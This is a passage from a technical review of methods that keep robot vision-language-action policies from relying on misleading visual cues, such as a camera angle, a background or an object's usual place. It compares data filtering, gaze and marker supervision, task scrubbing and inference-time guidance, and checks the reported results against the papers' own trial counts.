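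Whether a book was on top predicted the pull perfectly, while the white background coincided with a horizontal pull in only 60 of 80 cases. The policy relied on the background anyway. In front of white, it often pulled horizontally when a book was on top, making the book fall, and it succeeded in 11 of 25 trials.

Demo-SCORE, the rival method that identified the stacked book as the problem, trains a classifier to distinguish images of successful runs from images of failed ones. Every test run had a white background, so the classifier could not use the background to tell them apart. It could use the stacked book, because the robot mostly failed when one was present. Demo-SCORE will therefore tend to discard the demonstrations that show how to deal with a stacked book, which makes the original imbalance worse.

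CUPID traces each action back to the training data instead. The score of a demonstration is, apart from scaling,

the average over trial runs of R × (its influence on the actions in that run),

where R is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. Influence is an estimate of how much more likely those actions would become if the demonstration counted slightly more in training. Derivatives of the network's loss supply the estimate, so nobody has to retrain the policy once for each demonstration. When the robot wrongly pulled horizontally, the horizontal demonstrations in front of white had pushed it that way, so they scored badly. The rebalanced policy with the 84% success rate came from filtering out half of the data by this score. Methods that ranked demonstrations by how consistent they were preferred the horizontal pulls and barely improved the result.

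This approach doesn't require anyone to name the misleading cue, but the robot has to fail first. It used 25 trial runs here, and computing the scores takes about as much work as training the policy. It also depends on the 20 demonstrations that broke the pattern. If every white background had gone with a horizontal pull, no selection of demonstrations could have separated the background from the movement. Discarding demonstrations can also lower the success rate, as removing almost any of them did on one simulated task. The bookshelf robot chose the wrong movement for the right book, so the test does not show how well the method would work on a robot that grasps the wrong item.

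### Inventing requests for old images

Software can also add requests to existing recordings. Glossop and colleagues' method divides each recording into simple movements, such as "turn left" or "move the corn to the pot". At the points between movements, a vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, uses the image to generate an instruction for something else the robot could have done, along with a matching simple command. If the person put the corn in the pot and there was also a plate, the new instruction might be "put the corn on the plate". A separate policy trained on simple commands then generates the short movement, which becomes an alternative ending to the recording.

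The justification is a lower bound on the number of bits that the instruction contributes. If c is the simple command, then

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o).

H(c | o) grows when the same image appears with more distinct commands, and H(c | ℓ, o) shrinks when each instruction determines the command. With three equally common commands and perfect labels, the bound is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If 30% of the instructions came with one of the other two commands at random, the bound would fall to about 0.40 bits. Eleven people checked the method's labels and judged about 70% of the invented instructions correct. Many of the errors were movements that would have led to a collision, so the bound probably falls less than in this example.

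Most tests used a wheeled robot that was given instructions such as "move along the white wall" in an office, a kitchen area and a park. Glossop and colleagues report that the invented requests raised success by 27 percentage points, but their trial counts add up to a gain of about 33 points, from 23 to 68 successes in 135 attempts.

They also tested a real robot arm on six tasks, ten trials each, with other objects on the table. The reported total for the policy with invented requests is 35 successes in 60 trials, but the individual results add up to 32, compared with 19 for the ordinary policy. The improvement is probably real but less uniform than the total suggests. When asked to put a mushroom in a pot, the ordinary policy never succeeded, while the new one succeeded 8 times in 10. With a plate as the destination, the ordinary policy did better, succeeding 8 times to the new one's 4.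 Without the other objects, the two policies did about equally well (32 and 35 of 60), which suggests that the invented requests improved the robot's choice of object rather than its grasping.

### Much broader data

Pi-0.7, the later model in the pi family, uses far more varied data. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, trained it on data from many robots, videos of people doing tasks, general material from the internet and recordings of earlier policies, including their failures. Besides the task, the detailed labels in the training prompt can include the next step in words, a picture of how the scene should look after that step, a quality score and whether the robot made a mistake, such as doing the wrong step. A recording of a robot taking the wrong item can therefore serve as an example of what to avoid, and the user can ask for a run without mistakes.

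The pictures could also help the robot choose an object. While the robot runs, a separate image model generates a picture of what should happen next from the current camera view. Ai and colleagues say that such a picture often makes the goal clearer than words do. If the picture shows the gripper on the milk, the policy has less need to work out which carton "milk" refers to, but the image model must then choose the right carton.

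The pi-0.7 model reportedly follows varied, open-ended instructions in kitchens and bedrooms that it never saw in training. This is encouraging because such rooms are cluttered, but it is not a counterfactual test, since the requested action may also be the obvious one in that room. pi-0.7 also differs from pi-0.5 in its data, prompts and model, so better instruction following would not by itself show that varied demonstrations prevent wrong-object grasps.

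### What each approach costs

| Approach | Main cost | Cues it can weaken | Cues it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored or rearranged scenes (Chen and colleagues) | A simulator, or people to set up several layouts | An object's usual place | Object names that never vary, camera angle |
| Simulated objects (Zhao and colleagues) | Virtual objects and a simulator matched to the robot | The look of particular objects, lighting, table texture | Camera angle, which the simulator copies from the real robot |
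| Filtering (Agia and colleagues) | Failed trial runs, and about as much computing as training | Any cue to which the data contain exceptions | Cues without exceptions |
| Invented requests (Glossop and colleagues) | Many calls to a large model, and some wrong labels | The scene's usual task | An object's usual place, since the images stay the same |
| Broad data (Ai and colleagues) | Many robots and people to label recordings | Probably many | Hard to tell, since so much changed at once |

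The camera angle needs a separate fix, such as the demonstrations with a third object or the edited images that Xing and colleagues used. Combining methods would cover more cues than any single method, but none of these studies tested a combination on the same robot.

All the methods except filtering require someone to decide in advance what to vary. In a home, the robot might rely on a cue that no designer thought of, such as the shelf where a particular family keeps its tablets. Filtering could find that cue, but only after the robot had handed someone the wrong box several times.

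## Can a change in training make a robot use the right cue?

New demonstrations take time to collect, and generated ones need a simulator or a good image editor. Some researchers therefore keep the demonstrations they have and change how the policy learns from them. The kitchen recordings fit both the cup rule and the bowl rule, so a method has to add an assumption or information from another source. That information can come from trial runs, the people who gave the demonstrations, the pretrained model inside a VLA, or a separate program that finds objects.

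### Hiding parts of the image

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) introduces OREO, an early method that hides whole objects at random during training. OREO first trains a network to compress each image into a grid of codes from a list of 512. Patches that look alike tend to get the same or similar codes. For each training image, OREO then drops each code with a probability of one half, which removes the features at every grid position with that code. It doubles the remaining features to keep their overall strength about the same.

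In the kitchen, the bowl would vanish from half of the training images, and the policy would have to find the cup in those. But the cup would also vanish from half of the images, so the policy would get just as much practice at using the bowl. Once the bowl has moved, the policy may well behave like the equal blend, which missed the cup by 10 cm. OREO encourages the policy to use every object, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't identify cause and effect.

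OREO was tested on 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, as in de Haan and colleagues' experiments. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%, it raised the average score from 73.2% to 105.6%. The median rose only from 44.1% to 51.2%, so a few games account for much of the gain. The 2019 mask search scored 71.7% without its trial runs. In a driving simulator, OREO raised the share of completed navigation routes from 16.9% to 35.7%. It was not tested on a robot arm.

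In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the mask search to a simulated robot with two arms. They built on the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a policy that predicts a long sequence of movements at once. An image network turns the camera picture into 153,600 numbers, 512 for each cell of a 15-by-20 grid, and a random mask hides about half of them at each training step. After training, the researchers used trial runs to choose the best mask, as in the 2019 search.

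The right arm had to pick up a red cube and hand it to the left arm. Six other cubes stood in fixed places in every demonstration, but the researchers removed them for the test. The table gives the percentage of trials that reached each stage, averaged over three training runs of 50 trials each.

| Policy | Other cubes in the test | Touched the cube | Lifted it | Handed it over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
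| ACT | Six, as in training | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| ACT | None | 87 | 54 | 23 |
| Causal-ACT, best mask | None | 88 | 84 | 82 |
| Causal-ACT, random mask | None | 91 | 82 | 48 |
| Causal-ACT, nothing hidden | None | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| ACT, trained with varied extra cubes | None | 100 | 98 | 91 |

The paper's text gives Causal-ACT's handover rate as 88%, but its table lists 88% as the touch rate. Plain ACT touched the red cube almost as often as Causal-ACT, so the missing cubes mostly disrupted the lift and the handover rather than the choice of where to reach.

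Causal-ACT succeeded only 2% of the time with the full set of inputs, but this is probably not strong evidence that extra information does harm. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest two causes: the irrelevant information, and the fact that the policy never trained with nothing hidden. The second is probably enough to explain the result. An image is encoded as so many numbers that the share hidden in training almost always stayed within half a percentage point of 50%. Plain ACT, which always gets the full inputs, succeeded 23% of the time.

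The search has two weaknesses that would matter in a kitchen. Each number corresponds to one cell of the image, so a mask can hide six cubes that never move but not a bowl that moves around the counter. The trial runs also help only if some of them change the usual arrangement of the extra cubes, because otherwise a policy that relies on those cubes scores as well as one that doesn't. Varying the number, position and colour of the cubes in the demonstrations worked slightly better than the search, but it required new data.

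### Asking people what mattered

The demonstrator knows that the bowl is irrelevant, and some methods collect this knowledge along with the movements. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked. An eye tracker under the monitor followed the demonstrator's gaze, and software turned it into a mask g that is bright around the points the person looked at, in that frame and in those just before and after, and dark elsewhere. Training then minimises

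L_action + λ·(average squared difference between g and the policy's activation map),

where L_action is the usual imitation loss, λ sets the strength of the extra term, and the activation map shows which parts of the image the network responds to most. A driver who never glances at the dashboard light leaves it dark in the mask, so the network pays a penalty for responding to it. Once trained, the policy needs no eye tracker.

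The researchers collected 1,160 minutes of play on 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. When the previous action was printed on the screen, their method, which uses gaze data, improved on plain cloning by 27.1% on average, compared with 11.3% for OREO. On the unaltered games, both methods improved on plain cloning by 13.0%. Driving scores rose by about 8%. In two of the games, the method still did reasonably well with gaze data for only a fifth of the demonstrations, which would make the data cheaper to collect.

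Gaze is only a rough guide to what a person intends. Someone reaching for the cup will also look at the bowl to avoid knocking it over. The method's theory assumes that irrelevant things never attract the expert's gaze, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede that this isn't always true. They also say that gaze data may be hard to collect away from a screen and that their method doesn't address the copycat problem. They didn't test it on a robot arm.

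In CIVIL, a method by Dai and colleagues, the teacher deliberately points out the relevant objects. Before the demonstration, the teacher sticks small printed markers on them, and a camera tracks the markers' positions. During the demonstration, the teacher says things like "pick up the cup". A segmentation program finds the marked or mentioned objects and blacks out the rest of the image.

Training has two phases. In the first, the policy learns from the blacked-out images, and part of its internal summary must match the markers' positions. In the second, a new network learns to produce the same summary from the full image. If f is the first network, c the new one, x the arm's state, y the full image and y′ the blacked-out one, the second phase minimises

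the sum of ‖f(x, y′) − c(x, y)‖² over the recorded moments.

The robot can then work without markers or spoken prompts. But the second phase could reintroduce the shortcut. If the bowl stands beside the cup in every full image, the new network can match the summary by relying on the bowl. An optional step can prevent this. The teacher records extra images of the objects in new arrangements, using markers and prompts but not steering the arm. In two of the three simulated tasks, CIVIL had as many of these recordings as demonstrations, so part of its advantage there may come from training on more arrangements. One of the competing methods also learned from those images.

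Dai and colleagues tested CIVIL on a real robot arm in four tasks, adding a misleading object to each. In the picking task, a bowl stood in front of the cup in all 20 demonstrations, with a spam can, a pasta box and other items nearby. For the test, they moved the cup to new places and scattered the other objects. CIVIL succeeded more often than two other methods in all four tasks.

Ten people then taught the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, they gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations, or about nine with markers and speech. Trained on seven minutes of such data, CIVIL succeeded in over 77% of trials and plain cloning in about 40%, which fits 21 and 11 successes in 27 trials. CIVIL therefore did better even with fewer demonstrations. But the cup always started in the same position, and plain cloning failed to pick it up in 48% of trials, compared with 15% for CIVIL,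 so much of the gain came from better grasping. Eight of the ten participants had also interacted with robots before.

### Why the same demonstrations mislead some models more than others

A VLA already contains a model that links words to images, so its training could use that model instead of a person. Gerigk and colleagues measured how much the choice of model matters. They trained policies on two LIBERO-Spatial tasks, each filmed from a different camera angle, and then swapped the angles. Their shortcut rate is the share of swapped trials in which the gripper first closed nearer to the bowl position that had been paired with that camera angle in training.

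With the largest difference in angle, the shortcut rate was 99% for pi-0 and 100% for pi-0.5, but 0% for SmolVLA, a much smaller model. To find out why, the researchers kept SmolVLA's design and replaced the vision-language model inside it. The version with PaliGemma, the model inside pi-0, was the most prone to the shortcut. Qwen2.5-VL had the best average benchmark results of the vision-language models they tried, but the version with it also had a high shortcut rate and a low success rate.

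Earlier training on movements also affects which cue a robot uses. In a test with a misleading background colour, SmolVLA again had a shortcut rate of 0%, but a copy whose movement-generating part started from random weights had a rate of 100%.

In the swapped trials, SmolVLA avoided the wrong task but completed the right one only 10% of the time. It also relied on a scene shortcut in Zhang and colleagues' grocery test, so its resistance to a misleading camera angle did not extend to a misleading scene.

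Gerigk and colleagues also propose a way to predict the shortcut without running the robot. They take the internal state from which the policy generates its movement, h(x), for a swapped input x. They compare it with two reference states from the familiar pairings: c_task, which has the same instruction as x, and c_cue, which has the same camera angle. The action margin is

m(x) = (‖h(x) − c_task‖ − ‖h(x) − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

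Suppose the two reference states are 10 apart, and the new state is 8 from c_task and 3 from c_cue. The margin is then 0.5. A positive margin means the state is closer to the task that went with the camera angle. Across 21 cases (seven policies, each with three sizes of camera difference), the margin and the shortcut rate had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.83, so a case with a higher margin than another nearly always had a higher shortcut rate. The 21 cases are not independent, since each policy appears three times. The measure also needs images in which someone has swapped the suspected cue, so it can be used to compare models but not to find a cue that nobody thought of.

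To see where the shortcut comes from, the researchers blocked attention to the image or the words in one layer at a time. In early layers, the image pushed the state towards the wrong task. In SmolVLA, the words then moved it back towards the right task in later layers, but in models prone to the shortcut, the words had only a weak effect or pushed the state further towards the wrong task.

### Making the instruction harder to ignore

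Gerigk and colleagues' remedy, task scrubbing, makes the image a less convenient source of information about the task. It uses gradient reversal. Training normally adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces an error, and gradient reversal flips that direction for part of the network. Here, a small classifier looks at the average of the image tokens and guesses which task the demonstration shows. The classifier's weights change so that it guesses better. The same correction, with its sign flipped, reaches the part of the network that produces the image tokens, and that part changes so that the classifier guesses worse. The total loss is

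L = L_action + w·L_task,

where L_action is the error in the predicted movement, L_task is the classifier's error and w sets the strength of the effect. Because of the flip, the image part in effect minimises L_action − w·L_task.

The classifier's accuracy falls to chance during training, but a new classifier fitted afterwards can still identify the task from the image tokens, so scrubbing doesn't delete the information. According to Gerigk and colleagues, the features that reveal the task keep changing during training, so the instruction is the steadier signal.

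The table shows percentages before and after scrubbing in the camera-angle test, averaged over three training runs.

| Policy | Shortcut rate | Success, swapped angles | Success, familiar angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0 → 0 | 10 → 73 | 62 → 74 |
| MiniVLA | 100 → 0 | 0 → 26 | 50 → 44 |
| pi-0 | 99 → 0 | 0 → 48 | 70 → 69 |
| pi-0.5 | 100 → 28 | 0 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

For pi-0.5, scrubbing worked in two training runs but left a shortcut rate of about 90% in the third. It also reduced the model's successes on familiar pairings by a third. In the test with a misleading background, that success rate dropped even more, from 97% to 57%. On a real two-armed robot, cup colour and a blue towel in the background were both linked to one of two target places. A SmolVLA variant with an older vision-language model followed those cues in all 40 trials where they were swapped. After scrubbing, it succeeded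 in all 40.

A more direct approach penalised the policy for attending to the image. The measured influence of the words rose above 90% in every model, but the shortcut rate was still 68% for pi-0 and 79% for pi-0.5, so attention alone is a poor guide to what controls the arm.

Gerigk and colleagues had to set the strength w separately for each model, with values from 0.5 to 12 in the camera test, and they chose it by looking at results on swapped trials. Choosing it this way is possible only when someone knows the misleading cue. Each test also had only two tasks. With many tasks, the objects themselves may reveal the task, and scrambling their features could make the milk harder to find.

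LangForce tries to reward the policy directly for using the words. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, compare the probability of an action a given the image v alone with its probability given the image and the instruction ℓ, and aim to increase

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)].

Suppose the counter looks as it did in the soup demonstrations and someone asks for the milk. If the probability of reaching for the milk is 0.05 given the image alone and 0.8 given the image and the request, the ratio is 16, and its base-2 logarithm is 4 bits. If the request doesn't change the probability, the ratio is 1 and the logarithm is 0.

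The loss that Lian and colleagues use differs from this. They add 64 tokens that collect information for the movement generator. In one pass through the network, these tokens come before the instruction and can draw only on the image, while in another they come after it and can draw on both. The extra term rewards the model for predicting the instruction from the image and the first-pass tokens. Those tokens contain no information beyond what is in the image, so the term can't measure what the words contribute to the action. The method may work for another reason, perhaps because practice in predicting instructions preserves the model's language ability. Consistent with this, they show their model solving a maths problem after robot training, where the ordinary version produced gibberish.

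Training with the tokens and the new objective does seem to work. On four SimplerEnv tasks, success rose from 55.2% to 66.5%, while adding the tokens without the new objective gave 57.5%. On a real arm, the model trained this way succeeded in 97 of 120 vegetable-moving trials, compared with 71 for the ordinary version. With a red block, a colour absent from the demonstrations, it succeeded in nine of 30 trials, compared with two for the ordinary version and seven for pi-0.5. These figures count finished tasks, so they don't show how often the arm picked up the wrong object.

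Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, attribute the problem to the part of a VLA that generates movements. Each demonstration has many images and movements but only one instruction, and this part usually starts from random weights, so it quickly learns to rely on the images. They therefore first train it to predict movements from images alone, while keeping the vision-language model fixed. Then they add the instructions and continue training with both images and instructions.

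The first stage seems to teach exactly the habit that the method should prevent. Xu and colleagues justify it with the formula

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ p(a | v)·L(ℓ | v, a),

in which the image determines which movements are plausible and the words choose among them. This works only if the data show several movements in similar scenes. If the first stage gives the soup movement a probability of 0.999 and the milk movement 0.001, words that favour the milk by 50 to 1 still leave the odds at about 20 to 1 for the soup. The researchers pretrain on large, varied datasets, and without them the method did much worse on unfamiliar objects.

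The simulated pick-and-place test gives the clearest evidence because it compares the same network with and without the first stage. Adding that stage raised success from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar objects and from 66% to 92% with unfamiliar containers. On a real arm, APT succeeded in 90 of 110 trials, compared with 63 for pi-0.5.

Xu and colleagues also ran 80 trials in real clutter, with objects packed so tightly around the target that the arm had to push them aside first. APT succeeded in 60 and pi-0.5 in 43. With unfamiliar objects, pi-0.5 often confused items of similar colour, such as an eggplant and a grape. It sometimes pushed the target away and picked up something else in an earlier version of this test, reported in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025). Xu and colleagues say that APT made few such errors but give no count.

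### Marking the target

Another option is to have a separate program find and mark the target, and to train the policy to go to the mark. *Point What You Mean* (2025) draws a box around the target in the first camera image. The instruction then gives only the action, such as "pick up", and the box identifies the object. This helps when the target is hard to describe, such as one of two identical toothbrushes, provided someone can draw the box.

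Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) show in *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* how much an ordinary policy can need a change in training. They put one item on a table, such as ketchup, and asked the robot for either that item or a different one, such as mustard. They used four items and ran 20 trials for each of the 16 pairings of item on the table and item requested. Pi-0, pi-0-FAST and pi-0.5 often picked up the item on the table in more than 75% of trials even when asked for something else.

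In one method, an off-the-shelf vision-language model finds the requested object in each camera view and hides everything else. A second step replaces the object's appearance with its 3D shape. The policy trains only on demonstrations with a single object, so it never has to learn to choose between objects. If the requested object is absent, the policy should have nothing to reach for. On a real arm, the method beat ordinary vision-language-action models in tests with distracting objects, absent targets, changed backgrounds and unfamiliar objects in clutter.

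The remaining errors come mainly from the program that finds the object. If it picks the right box of tablets in 90% of scenes, the arm can hardly succeed in more than 90%. The policy cannot detect a mistake, because it receives only the shape of the chosen box, and the wrong box may have the same shape. In *FIT-MAC*, described at the start, the vision-language model chose the wrong bowl and the arm grasped it. Hiding the neighbouring objects also prevents the policy from seeing obstacles that the arm should avoid.

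The segmentation program can also lose an object partway through the task. Task-VIOLA, a method compared with CIVIL, received the target's outline while it ran, yet it succeeded in under 15% of real trials. Dai and colleagues attribute this partly to the segmentation program, which often failed once the gripper touched the object. CIVIL avoids the problem because it uses the program only during training. However, running the program during the task allows a box on a screen to show the robot's choice before the arm moves, so a person could catch an error in time.

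### Different tests, different shortcuts

These methods faced very different tests, and in some of them the arm could not have taken a wrong object.

| Method | Where the extra information comes from | Hardest test | Could the arm take a wrong object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OREO (Park and colleagues) | An assumption that every object matters | Planted cue in games, simulated driving | No arm |
| Causal-ACT (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) | Trial runs | Planted cubes, simulated arms | No, the test removed the other cubes |
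| GABRIL (Banayeeanzade and colleagues) | The demonstrator's gaze | Planted cue in games, simulated driving | No arm |
| CIVIL (Dai and colleagues) | Markers and speech | Planted cues among other objects, real arm | Yes |
| Task scrubbing (Gerigk and colleagues) | The instruction | Planted colour and background, real arm | No, only a wrong destination |
| APT (Xu and colleagues) | Pretraining on movements | Tight clutter, real arm | Yes |
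| Marked target (Vo and colleagues) | A separate vision-language model | Clutter, real arm | Yes |

When researchers plant a misleading cue in a scene, they can tell which shortcut a training method has removed, but the planted cue is usually the only strong misleading one there. Tests in real clutter are more like conditions in a home, but a robot may score better in them because it grasps or pushes better rather than because it uses the right cue.

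A policy that relies more on the words may also replace a scene shortcut with an instruction shortcut. Xu and colleagues tested for both shortcuts on LIBERO-PRO. In each cell, the first number is the percentage success rate after objects swapped places, and the second is the rate after the request changed.

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi-0.5 | 20 / 1 | 17 / 1 | 38 / 0 |
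| LangForce | 11 / 48 | 10 / 10 | 4 / 11 |
| APT, movement training kept out of the vision-language model | 44 / 48 | 7 / 10 | 23 / 11 |
| APT, whole network trained | 62 / 62 | 24 / 17 | 10 / 20 |

LangForce did better than pi-0.5 on changed requests and worse on moved objects in every suite. Xu and colleagues suspect that it relies so heavily on the words that it neglects the layout. APT avoided most of these losses, but both of its versions did much worse than pi-0.5 on moved objects in LIBERO-Goal. The researchers say that APT usually went for the right target there but hit obstacles. Because these policies were trained separately, the table can't show that relying more on the words caused the losses.

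The gains on changed requests are also doubtful. The near-zero scores for pi-0.5 seem to come from the faulty LIBERO-PRO code, which delivered the old instruction. With the corrected code, pi-0.5 scored 53%, 11% and 21% on these three suites. LangForce scored lower on all three. The better version of APT scored nine points higher than pi-0.5 on Spatial and six higher on Object, but one lower on Goal. LangForce and APT were presumably tested with working code, because a policy that followed the old instruction would have scored close to zero.

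Gerigk and colleagues changed which cue went with which instruction but never moved a target to a new place. A scrubbed policy might therefore still reach for where the milk used to be after someone moves it.

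## Can a trained robot be corrected while it runs?

Task scrubbing, markers and mirrored scenes all change how a policy trains, but some researchers correct a robot's movements as it runs, without changing the trained policy. They run the policy twice for the same moment, once normally and once with some information withheld. The difference between the two predictions shows how much that information contributed, and they strengthen or weaken its contribution before the arm moves. Image generators use the same technique, called classifier-free guidance, to make a picture match its caption more closely.

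### Withholding the target object

Policy Contrastive Decoding (PCD), from Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, paints the requested object out of the camera image. If the policy is just as likely to make a movement when the cup is missing, that movement doesn't depend on the cup. PCD makes such movements less likely by setting the new probability of an action a in proportion to

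π(a | o, ℓ) · [π(a | o, ℓ) / π(a | ô, ℓ)]^α,

where o is the image, ô is the image without the target, ℓ is the instruction and α sets the strength.

Suppose the bowl has moved away from the cup, and the policy gives a 60% probability to reaching beside the bowl and 40% to reaching for the cup. With the cup painted out, the probabilities are 90% and 10%. If α is 1, reaching beside the bowl scores 0.6 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.4 and reaching for the cup scores 0.4 × 0.4/0.1 = 1.6. After rescaling the scores to sum to 100%, the probability of reaching for the cup is 80%. If α is 0.2, it is only 49%.

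A detection program finds the object in the first image, or a person clicks on it. A second program tracks the object through the later images, and a third fills in the background where the object stood. Some policies, such as pi-0, output movements without probabilities. For these, PCD draws 24 candidate movements and estimates their probabilities from how they cluster.

In SIMPLER, over nine tasks with 300 trials each, PCD raised the success rate from 16.8% to 25.3% for OpenVLA (the model behind OpenVLA-OFT), from 13.8% to 17.9% for a small policy called Octo, and from 63.9% to 69.6% for pi-0. The best value of α differed between policies, and Wu and colleagues compared the values on these same nine tasks. On a real arm, over six tasks with 20 trials each, PCD raised pi-0's average success rate by 108%. Relative gains like this can look large when the starting rate is low. In the cube-stacking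 task, for example, the rate doubled when successes rose from one in 20 to two.

A finished task is also weak evidence of which object the arm chose, but success in one simulated task, moving one item near another, depends on that choice. OpenVLA's success rate on this task barely changed (58.7% to 59.0%), and pi-0's rise from 67.3% to 72.3% could be chance. Only Octo clearly improved, from 3.7% to 9.0%.

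If the detector finds nothing, the two images are identical and the policy acts as it would without PCD. So when the requested milk is missing from the counter, PCD won't stop the arm from taking the butter. If the detector outlines the wrong carton, the formula strengthens the movement toward that carton.

### Withholding the instruction

Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), from Fang and colleagues, withholds the instruction instead. If a₀ is the movement the policy predicts without the instruction and a_ℓ is the movement it predicts with it, the arm makes the movement

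a₀ + ω·(a_ℓ − a₀),

where ω is the guidance scale. At a scale of 1, this is the policy's ordinary movement. Suppose the policy moves 4 cm left without the instruction and 2 cm left with it. The instruction then contributes 2 cm to the right. A scale of 1.5 gives −4 + 1.5 × 2 = −1, or 1 cm left, and a scale of 3 gives −4 + 3 × 2 = 2, or 2 cm right.

At the larger scale, the arm moves in a direction that neither prediction contained. Fang and colleagues found that raising the scale reduced the influence of the scene's usual task, but raising it too far made movements less accurate. They chose 1.5 for pi-0 and pi-0.5, and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relies more on the scene.

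The simplest way to get a₀ is to give the policy a blank instruction. But the policy was never trained on blank instructions, so Fang and colleagues also trained a separate model on the same demonstrations without instructions. The table shows pi-0.5's results on LIBERO-CF, their benchmark of changed requests, as percentages of trials.

| Version | Touched requested object | Touched usual object | Finished requested task | Finished usual task |
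|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| CAG, blank instruction | 40.5 | 59.8 | 16.8 | 43.5 |
| CAG, separate model | 46.3 | 52.2 | 21.7 | 36.2 |

With the separate model, the arm completed the usual task 24.7 percentage points less often, but the requested task only 8.5 points more often. CAG therefore often stopped the arm from doing the usual task without getting it to complete the requested one. CAG helped OpenVLA-OFT less, raising contact with the requested object from 4.7% to 5.8% with a blank instruction and to 11.3% with a separate model.

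Fang and colleagues used the version with a separate model for the white-cup trials on the real arm. Each row of the next table combines 20 trials, ten for each of two requests that had only one demonstration.

| Objects | Wrong object, pi-0.5 | Wrong object, with CAG | Finished, pi-0.5 | Finished, with CAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coke, Sprite and Fanta cans | 1 | 0 | 12 | 15 |
| Tape, mustard and Pringles | 6 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
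| Three identical white cups | 15 | 13 | 4 | 7 |
| Three identical cans of corn | 7 | 7 | 10 | 13 |

CAG stopped the robot from confusing objects that look different, but it made almost no difference when identical objects differed only in location. The paper reports a gain of 16.6 points in choosing the right object in the two location tests, but the individual trials, including those with the practised request, add up to a gain of 5 points (from 37 to 40 correct choices out of 60).

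Adding a second demonstration helped about as much as adding CAG. On four requests it had practised little, pi-0.5 succeeded in 8 of 40 trials (ten per request) after one demonstration of each. Adding CAG raised this to 20, and adding a second demonstration instead raised it to 22. With both, it succeeded 30 times. With CAG but no demonstrations of these requests, it never succeeded on three of the four. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that CAG cannot create a skill that the policy lacks.

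*Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Residual Semantic Steering (RSS), which uses nearly the same formula but also retrains the policy. A language model rewrites each instruction in many ways, such as "fetch the apple" for "pick up the red fruit", and the policy learns to make the same movement for all of them.

Many of Zhan and colleagues' tests garble or remove the instruction and count how often the robot still does the original task. With a blank instruction, the subtraction raised pi-0.5's success from 50% to 70%. Zhan and colleagues count this as robustness, though it shows reliance on the scene. Another test, which recombines familiar objects into new tasks, is closer to a counterfactual test. On it, the unmodified policy scored 49.7%, the subtraction alone 48.0%, and training on reworded instructions alone 55.7%.

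### When the instruction pulls the wrong way

CAG helps when the scene pulls the arm toward the wrong object and the instruction pulls it toward the right one. But Zhang and colleagues found, by masking parts of pi-0.5, that an instruction can also pull the arm toward an object's old place. If someone has moved the milk from the left of the counter to the right, the word "milk" might still draw the arm left, so that the policy moves it 1 cm left without the instruction and 2 cm left with it. Counting left as negative, the instruction contributes −1 cm, and CAG with a scale of 1.5 gives −1 + 1.5 × (−1) = −2.5. The arm then moves 2.5 cm left instead of 2 cm, which takes it further from the milk.

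Zhang and colleagues observed this in simulation. After the alphabet soup and the butter were swapped, pi-0.5 closed its gripper on the soup in 21 of 50 trials. With CAG, it did so in only 5, and most of the other trials ended at the butter, which now stood where the soup had been. CAG helped with the orange juice, however, raising the count from 14 to 47 of 50.

Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), their own method, treats the two effects of the instruction separately. Pi-0.5 refines each run of movements in ten steps, and at each step it computes a velocity v, which says how to change the draft. PSG computes the velocity twice more. In one extra pass, the main camera's image tokens can't read the names of objects, which blocks the route that helps the policy find them. In the other, the action tokens can't read the instruction directly. The differences are

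v_g = v − v(image route blocked),
v_d = v − v(direct route blocked),

and PSG replaces v with

v + a·v_g − b·v_d, where a = 5 and b = 1.

In the milk example, we can treat each velocity as the movement it produces, in centimeters. The normal velocity is −2. With the image route blocked it is −2.5, so v_g is +0.5, a weak pull toward the milk. With the direct route blocked it is −0.5, so v_d is −1.5, a strong pull toward the old place. PSG gives −2 + 5 × 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so the arm moves 2 cm right. CAG can't make this correction because it measures only the sum of the two effects, +0.5 − 1.5 = −1.

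The table compares the methods on LIBERO and LIBERO-PRO. The first number in each pair is the percentage of trials in which the first object the gripper closed on was the requested one (for tasks without grasping, the first object it touched). The second is the percentage of tasks finished. The last two columns average over the Object, Goal and Spatial suites.

| Version of pi-0.5 | Original tasks, finished | Moved objects, LIBERO-Object | Moved objects, three suites | Changed requests, three suites |
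|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 96.7 | 22.0 / 16.6 | 62.6 / 31.7 | 44.6 / 29.6 |
| CAG, blank instruction | 87.7 | 26.6 / 16.4 | 61.1 / 29.6 | 47.7 / 32.1 |
| PSG | 95.2 | 52.6 / 40.8 | 76.5 / 44.7 | 50.4 / 34.3 |
| RSS | 96.6 | 78.8 / 54.8 | 78.7 / 46.1 | 58.8 / 37.1 |

PSG more than doubled both figures for moved grocery items but lowered the score on the original tasks by 1.5 points. Nearly all of the gain came from the robot going to the right place. Once the gripper had closed on the right item, the unmodified policy finished the task 75% of the time, compared with 78% for PSG.

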